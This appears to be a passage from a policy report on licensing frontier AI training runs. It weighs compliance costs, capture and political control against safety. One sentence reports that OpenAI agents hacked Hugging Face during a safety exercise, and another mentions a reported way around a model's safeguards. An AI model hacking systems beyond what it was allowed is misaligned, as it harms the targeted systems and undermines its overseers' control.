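As critics expect, compliance costs take up a larger share of investment for smaller developers. Investment grows 33-fold from the top row to the bottom row while compliance costs grow less than twofold, so the smallest developer's share is 19 times the largest's. But the amounts are small, and the analysis calls them negligible.

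Its assumptions understate the burden on smaller developers, though. The investment figure includes buying all the chips and €41 million for a year's staff, which The Future Society derived from half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, staff make up two thirds of the total. A startup with a tenth of that payroll would invest about €23 million and spend 3.5 percent of it on compliance, and one that rented its chips would spend a larger share still. The estimate also leaves out the safety testing that big companies already did, which a new company would have to set up from scratch. It excludes the cost of cybersecurity and any cost of waiting for permission to train, which the European draft did not require.

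AEI, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, argues in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that advocates of safety laws play down compliance costs. The author asked leading language models to read bills and estimate the hours of work involved. For three earlier bills, the models often came close to the official figures at first but predicted higher costs in later years. This is odd evidence and weak support for any particular cost figure, because language models have no access to developers' accounts.

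Official estimates can be vague too. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* describes an assessment of rules that would make businesses review the risks of processing personal data. The estimated first-year cost ranged from $89 million to $354 million, depending on how many businesses the rules would cover. By contrast, a frontier license would have few applicants, but nobody knows what each would pay.

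### The critics of 2023

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that nobody could enforce a license for long. Malicious developers would ignore it, and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier of constant quality became 44 times cheaper. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, took 384 chips running for 60 days, which they estimated would cost under $1 million. They thought licensing would bring a few years' delay at most.

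Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, which would create new risks. A security flaw in one model would expose thousands of applications built on it. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, someone rejected by one employer might be rejected everywhere. A few developers would decide what people could discuss with chatbots, and might shift users' opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to have many academics, companies and nonprofits building and testing advanced models.

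Falcon is a poor example for the case against a frontier license. Even if its Nvidia A100 chips had run at top speed throughout, training would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, too little even to require registration under the Center for AI Policy's first bill. The two arguments also conflict, since a license that everyone can evade will not leave the market to a few firms. Both can hold only if some developers evade the license while others comply. A criminal group can ignore the law, but a startup has to comply because it needs investors, a cloud contract and customers. A license could then burden honest newcomers without stopping the people it was meant to stop.

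Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai and a long-standing supporter of open-source AI, was more alarmed. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a computer or a pen. He concludes that a government that insists on safety will end up letting the public use only a restricted service, while people inside the company keep the full model. These insiders can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the model, or to get a job at the company or the agency that controls it.

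Howard argued that licensing makes this worse because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. He called it "a potent centralization force" and thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He argued that developing a model cannot do harm until somebody uses it. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

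Later events have weakened that last step. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, before any customer was involved. Much of the concentration Howard feared has also happened without licensing. Leading American companies already sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, and Anthropic initially chose not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Licensing can therefore be blamed only for the additional developers it would exclude.

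The growing lead is now the most important part of Howard's argument. If access to the best model speeds up research on the next one, a newcomer that has to wait two months loses more than two months' rent, because its rivals pull further ahead in that time. METR's estimate that AI use had accelerated Anthropic's progress is some evidence for this. On the other side, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote when set to do open-ended research. The two findings are compatible, since METR was looking at well-specified tasks.

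Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI to improve quickly and to change society a great deal, though at a pace set mostly by people and organizations. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that do not depend on restricting access. They say the most neglected of these protections is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. They also fault some of the industry's strongest critics for treating slower progress as the main way to stay safe. On this view, a training license is mostly a distraction because it would use political effort to delay models that will spread anyway.

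### Would a high threshold spare them?

Supporters of licensing reply that small developers would never need to apply. How true this is depends on the threshold. At the European Commission's figures for the H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours:

10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 5.6 million

At $2 an hour, the smallest run that each threshold would cover costs roughly this much in rent:

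| Threshold | Cheapest covered run | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $11 million | 89 percent |
| 10^26 FLOP | $112 million | 9 percent |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.1 billion | 1 percent |

The startup's $50 million run would use about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would need a license from ControlAI's proposed regulator but not under a threshold of 10^26. Critics therefore have a good case against a threshold of 10^25, and it gets stronger each year as chips become cheaper. A threshold of 10^26 would impose a noticeable burden, but probably not a decisive one for a company that can raise $112 million for computing alone.

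Recent laws and bills avoid the problem by basing their requirements partly on the company's size. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an Illinois law, effective in 2028, that uses the same revenue threshold and adds outside verification. Neither law requires a license. The federal FRONTIER Act would require only "very large" frontier developers to retain an outside verifier, and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill exempts anyone who spends less than $1 billion on training.

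Revenue thresholds protect entrants well but weaken safety somewhat. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still fall below the threshold. Spending thresholds would cover that company, but they depend on how spending is counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would leave out discarded branches of training and repeated computations. Developers could use such exclusions to omit much of their work, and a company might then present itself as a small developer because only its final, successful run counted.

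Another reply is that a frontier run already costs more than most firms can raise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs in June 2026. The institute suggested that with so few companies, the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors who would have to start from scratch.

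But the count of five includes only survivors, and the list changes. Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both started in 2023, and within about two years both had models that competed with the leaders'. Each had a rich backer, so a $10 million bill would not have stopped either one. A scorecard that rewarded past forecasts might have stopped them, or an investor might have hesitated to pay for chips without knowing whether the license would be granted. An established company can cover that gap in funding from its sales. For the few newcomers with enough money to reach the frontier, unpredictable decisions are therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance.

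### Entry in other licensed industries

Banking offers some evidence on how regulation affects new entrants. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors opened more than 100 new banks a year in the United States, and afterwards almost none. Many people blamed the stricter regulation that followed. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) with a model of entry decisions from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in the rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Regulation could account for up to a quarter of the decline, which is a large effect.

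If fewer new developers entered the AI market after a licensing law passed, that would not prove the law was the cause, since rising training costs could also keep them out. Banking is easier for newcomers in one respect, because a small bank can survive by serving one town, while a developer with a mediocre general-purpose model competes with better ones everywhere.

The need for approval has not stopped small drug companies from inventing, but it affects how they sell their drugs. A biotechnology firm often develops a drug through its early trials and then sells or licenses it to a large company that can afford the later ones. The Food and Drug Administration can waive its application fee for a small company's first drug, but this helps little because trials cost far more than the fee. AI startups might likewise end up selling their methods to a company that already holds a license instead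 of competing with it.

Patents and other exclusive rights protect an approved drug for years, so a new drug company can recover the cost of approval. An AI developer would not get comparable protection, and its model may be outdated within a year, so the same delay and expense would hurt an AI startup more than a drug startup.

TerraPower, a well-funded newcomer to nuclear power that Bill Gates helped to found, won the permit for its Wyoming reactor. An AI company with similar backing could probably assemble an equally thorough application, but it could not survive a two-year wait.

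### Open models and Chinese developers

Developers who publish their weights face a problem that fee exemptions don't solve. Mowshowitz read the 2024 bill's deployment conditions as a ban on the most capable open models. The bill would also require permits for weights, and officials would consider how well an applicant keeps people without permits from getting access. Everyone who downloaded such a model would therefore presumably need a permit.

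A license for training alone would not have to exclude developers who plan to publish their weights. They could guard the weights during the run like anyone else, and the licensor could decide about publication once it had test results. But a developer whose whole plan was to publish would risk spending tens of millions of dollars on a model it had to keep private. If the licensor instead considered the release plan at the start, it might treat planned publication as the kind of leak its security rules are meant to prevent.

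If licensing ended the release of large open models, people who never train a model would also have fewer choices. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* says open models are valuable because startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and because many businesses and government bodies hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. It also calls open models essential for academic research.

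New developers would probably turn to Chinese models. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, some months behind the strongest American models, and a US training license would not apply to a Chinese company training in China. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post complained that the 2024 bill treated America as the only country with real computers, and predicted that places with fewer rules would quickly overtake the US.

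Anyone could still download a Chinese model and use it to compete, which weakens the fear that licensing would leave a few American companies without rivals. Licensing is most likely to exclude American developers that want to publish large models, and excluding them would do little for safety if similar weights were available from abroad. Congress could try to keep those weights out by restricting possession, as the Sanders–Casar bill would for models with a banned trait. If the restriction worked, American startups would lose the Chinese models too and would have to buy access from licensed companies.

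## Whether companies or politicians would control the licensor

Jeremy Howard warned in 2023 that an AI licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, so it matters who would control it. Critics of licensing often merge three claims: that companies asked for licenses to protect themselves from competition, that companies would shape the rules whatever their motives, and that officials would use the license for political ends. Each claim rests on different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

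Industry control of a regulator is usually called regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it as requiring both that a policy harm the public interest and that industry influence cause the harm. A bad rule that officials devised on their own is therefore not capture. Licensing that a company requested would be capture only if it harmed the public.

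### What the companies asked for

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Altman's request for licensing in May 2023 looked like a clear example. That same month, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licensing the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Anthropic asked for tests, which Congress could make compulsory, but did not ask for a license.

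Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival companies of seeking regulatory capture. Meta had its own interest in opposing licensing, since it published its models' weights and a licensing requirement might have stopped it from doing so. Wei and colleagues cite LeCun among several industry figures whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests.

OpenAI's position then changed. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed prior approval system like Europe's, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz's question was leading, and the European Union does not require approval before a company trains a general-purpose model. Still, two years earlier Altman had proposed an agency with the power to grant and revoke licenses.

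In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The blueprint also calls for security rules for unreleased weights and periodic outside assessments of how companies use powerful models internally, but it would not require developers to get permission before training.

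Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, proposing something close to a deployment license. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

OpenAI's later opposition to licensing is some evidence against the claim that it wanted protection from competitors. A company that expected licensing to shut out competitors should have kept asking for it, especially since OpenAI had more of them by 2025, including DeepSeek. But self-interest could also explain the change. In 2023 Congress had no licensing bill to vote on, so supporting the idea carried little risk and made the company look responsible. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing models often, and waiting for approval would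 have slowed it down. The new administration also disliked regulation. The reversal is therefore evidence against a lasting plan to shut out competitors, but it is little evidence of what Altman wanted in 2023.

The split between OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to explain by competition alone. Both are leading developers with similar reasons to fear newcomers, yet only one wants the government to be able to block releases.

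Experts have rarely described protection from competition as the companies' main aim. It came up in only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024. One interviewee said AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation against competitors because they had not succeeded commercially, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant to billion-dollar training runs, which few firms could afford anyway. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend money to comply.

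OpenAI's blueprint could favor established companies even without a license. In it, OpenAI promises not to lock "today's industry structure into law", but the Institute for Security and Technology compares the blueprint's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup would reach on entering the frontier tier. The burden on startups depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and evaluations, and the blueprint specifies neither. For sensitive work, federal agencies would also have to avoid products that rely on unevaluated frontier models, which would favor companies whose models CAISI had already tested. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks, which would benefit any company that now has to follow several.

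Some companies may just want predictable rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the administration's plan for vetting models left some in the industry yearning for regulation like President Biden's, although the industry had bet heavily on President Trump. A company can prefer clear rules to sudden orders without wanting to exclude competitors.

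### How companies could shape the rules

Companies could still shape a licensing system they never asked for. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They counted in how many interviews people described each kind of influence as important in AI policy.

| Kind of influence | Interviews |
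|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers measure the experts' concerns rather than how much any policy changed. The interviewer showed them a list of mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers, and nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models took part. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

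Companies could influence a licensor without bribes or threats through agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems and solutions officials consider. A new licensor would probably start from the safety policies that companies have already written. Those policies differ, for example in how far a run can go between tests. If officials adopted the loosest rule because a respected company used it, they could miss a dangerous ability for most of a run.

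The Institute for Security and Technology finds a similar weakness in OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI would write the methods for measuring progress toward AI that improves itself, but it would develop them with the companies and use measurements they supply. The institute argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". It accepts that the companies have to contribute, since they employ most of the experts. It proposes that the public body publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

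Licensing a training run would depend more on company expertise than evaluating a model before release would. Evaluators can run their own tests on a finished model, but a licensor considering a planned run would rely mainly on the applicant's small training runs and unpublished research, and the applicant could choose which results to show. Wei and colleagues call this information management. Their interviewees gave examples such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

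People also move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French official known for criticizing the technology industry, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in Europe's AI Act that would have exempted the company. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few experts were independent of the industry. A licensor would have to recruit from the companies it regulates, and its staff would know that the same companies might hire them back at much higher pay.

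Companies or politicians with influence over the licensor would probably weaken its rules more often than tighten them. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all, and some cited industry efforts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The three arguments that most often accompanied them all favor fewer rules: regulation stifles innovation, it is red tape, and the national interest is at stake. The count also includes contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law, so it covers much more than influence over regulators.

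In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a 2014 book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter report that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. One explanation they give is that single-industry regulators have become rarer. An AI licensor would be a single-industry regulator, overseeing perhaps five or ten companies. The older danger of rules that protect established firms may therefore be more serious for AI than their general finding suggests.

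### What the drug regulator shows about capture

Capture theory predicts that large, established firms will do better under regulation than small, new ones. Several studies of drug companies fit this prediction, finding that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drugs faster for firms with more employees or more applications. Stigler would have taken such results as a sign that the large firms controlled the agency.

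Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, tests that inference with a mathematical model in which no company has any political influence of its own. The regulator watches trials of a new drug and has to decide when it has seen enough. Early approval pleases patients, but approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation. Evidence of harm builds up like this:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

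X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random variation. The typical error in the regulator's estimate of μ is σ/√t, so the regulator must wait four times as long to halve the error.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a regulator wants the certainty that 12 months of evidence would provide, and a familiar company's earlier products have already provided 8 months' worth. The company waits 4 more months and a newcomer waits 12, though the regulator favors neither. Carpenter's regulator has no fixed target, but the result is similar. Companies that submit more products can expect faster approval and a better chance of it, even if their safety record is worse than average.

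The first drug for a disease gets approved faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better, because patients with no treatment push regulators hardest for approval. An AI licensor might face similar pressure from customers or the military when a company plans the first model with some valuable ability, and less when a third company wants to match it.

If newcomers waited longer for AI licenses than established companies did, the delay would harm them, but it would not prove that those companies controlled the licensor. Rules against lobbying or conflicts of interest would not help the newcomers. The licensor could help them more by accepting evidence from outside testers.

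The FDA's history also fits poorly with the idea that an industry always controls its regulator. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a history of how the agency came to control access to the drug market, attributes much of its influence to its reputation for protecting the public. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book, quotes the former biotechnology executive G. Kirk Raab as saying of the FDA, "They own you body and soul." A company that fears the agency can still lobby it, but Raab's remark suggests that the industry did not control the FDA.

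A regulator may be worth having even if companies influence it. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, in which a regulation does less good than it could, from strong capture, in which it does more harm than good. Suppose a licensing law prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion. If companies win exemptions that reduce the benefit by $3 billion, the law still leaves the public $3 billion better off. If the exemptions reduce the benefit by $7 billion, the public would be better off without the law. Moss and Carpenter find little credible evidence of strong capture and suspect it is rare.

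They also warn against assuming capture whenever an industry benefits. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcasting spectrum, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and a coauthor found no evidence that the stations had improperly influenced the decision. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported it.

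### How the government controlled releases in 2026

Politicians can also influence a regulator. Research that Moss and Carpenter summarize found that political appointees at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration measurably changed how the agency responded to accidents, beyond the industry's influence. The FDA's reputation has not protected it from the government either. In Asterisk, a former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book wrote that many colleagues had left within a few months, some because they were laid off and others because they were frustrated.

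Before the events of June 2026, the James Madison Institute, a think tank, argued that any regulatory choke point for AI would "inevitably become a tool of political power". It preferred that companies share new models with CAISI voluntarily. The following weeks showed that an administration can exert pressure without a licensing law.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that planned a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorize any mandatory license or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Just Security observed that the administration would have needed authority from existing law or a new act of Congress to impose such a requirement lawfully, and the order cited none.

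On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, since a company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign has little choice. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

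OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limit to pressure from the administration and warns that such moves could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

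The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models. In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

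The Center for American Progress, which Conner also wrote for, argues that the program is voluntary in name only. It reasons that no single step created a licensing system, but that any company would hesitate to refuse a request after the action against Anthropic. The administration says that participation is voluntary and that it has created no license. That accurately describes the order, but it does not explain why OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request, or what would have happened if the company had refused.

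Several facts make political motives plausible. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the June 12 decision apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards. No formal test or agreed threshold supported the decision. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were concerned about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

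Some evidence weighs against the view that officials restricted Anthropic's models to punish the company. The models had powerful hacking abilities, and a way around their safeguards would be a real reason to act. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model, though OpenAI had better relations with the administration. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Together these facts show that officials had great discretion and few checks on it, but not that they used it to punish Anthropic.

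The center's worst cases are hypothetical. It imagines officials letting one political party but not the other use a new model before an election, or delaying a company's release while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. With an unpublished framework, outsiders might never find out.

All these events concerned finished models. No official stopped a training run, and both companies remained free to start new ones. A training licensor with the same discretion could be harder to check. If it refused a run, the model would not exist, so nobody could prove the licensor's forecast wrong, and customers would not notice a loss as Anthropic's did at once when Fable 5 disappeared.

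### Powers the government already has over training

A president who wanted to control training could use some existing laws. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 review by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concludes that existing law could not support a full licensing system, but that several statutes could support parts of one.

| Existing power | How officials might use it | Main limit |
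|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Allocate scarce chips to companies that meet government conditions | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
| Export controls | Require a license to share models or chips with foreigners | Published software is generally exempt |
| Emergency economic powers | Set safety conditions on deals with foreign customers | The emergency must come at least partly from abroad |
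| Federal contracts and grants | Require certain training practices in return for money | A company can refuse the money |
| Consumer protection law | Sue developers over unfair practices and settle on safety conditions | The government must proceed case by case |

The Defense Production Act could come closest to a training license. Officials might use it to give chips only to developers that met their requirements, or to order the others to prioritize different work over dangerous models. The institute considered this use unprecedented and unlikely. The act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

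The institute was more confident about export controls, which it predicted would soon be used in new ways to oversee AI. The Commerce Department can require a license for a particular export by sending the company a letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. In August 2022 such a letter stopped Nvidia from shipping certain chips to China and Russia without a license. Export law can treat showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the department also has considerable power over models sold domestically.

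Export controls are a clumsy way to regulate training. They could stop a developer from employing foreign researchers on a run or using a data center abroad, but not from training at home with American staff. Because published software is exempt, they usually don't apply to a developer that has already published its weights. A company unsure of getting an export license might even choose to publish its weights instead.

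Even without a licensing law, officials can press companies through export controls, contracts and informal requests, none of which requires them to publish a standard for judging models. A well-written licensing law could therefore reduce political discretion, but a badly written one would add the power to stop training to those officials already have.

### Safeguards against both kinds of control

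Published criteria would have helped most in June 2026, when outsiders could have used a standard set in advance by the Commerce Department to check whether Fable 5 failed it and whether GPT-5.6 faced the same test. Developers could train a model to pass a test whose questions they knew, so the licensor should publish its methods and pass marks but keep the questions secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly argues that, when deciding which models to cover, the government should treat a public number or a classified assessment as a first screen, add tests for dangerous abilities, and be able to update the criteria.

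Updating the licensing criteria gives companies another chance to influence them. The Institute for Security and Technology wants the usual American procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons for each change. The procedure makes private deals harder, but it is slow, and companies can afford to send far more comments than anyone else.

Deadlines protect applicants from officials who would rather delay than refuse. The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead if the evaluator missed the deadline, which gives companies a reason to want an overworked evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead. A workable rule for training licenses might allow one 30-day extension with written reasons, after which a judge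 could order a decision. Adequate funding would make missed deadlines rarer. The institute estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks expert staff and secure computing facilities would strain that budget more than the computation for tests.

Appeals would let refused applicants challenge favoritism. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Center for American Progress wants court review, compulsory disclosure and possibly a power for Congress to overturn restrictions on a model. A useful appeal would need a judge within days, because both restrictions in 2026 ended within three weeks, before most courts could have heard full arguments.

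Judges could check whether officials followed their published criteria, but would struggle to tell whether a forecast was sound. Appeals also favor approval, because a refused company will sue and the people a wrongly approved model might harm usually can't. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill tried to correct this by letting a second official challenge an agency head who was too lenient.

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for the companies they regulated for a time after they leave. This reduces the temptation to please a future employer. OpenAI's blueprint proposes hiring from industry but doesn't mention a cooling-off period. AI changes so fast, though, that an expert might lose much of their value to employers during a two-year ban, and would hesitate to join the licensor. Higher pay would help, as Wei and colleagues suggest. A narrower rule that barred officials only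 from companies whose applications they had decided might deter fewer experts. Staff hired from a company should likewise stay out of its cases.

Outside boards can question both the companies and the licensor's leaders, but their members may not be independent. Academics often rely on AI companies for funding and computing power. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small circle of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, who had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. A board would need its own budget and computing power, and some members from fields such as aviation safety or public health. Moss and Carpenter also mention appointing official "devil's advocates", who would argue against the agency's preferred view, and having the White House review agencies' failures to act as well as their rules.

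Fixed terms could give board members some protection from a president who disliked their advice. The head of the licensor would be harder to protect, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Congress could still require the licensor to publish the board's advice whenever the head overruled the board.
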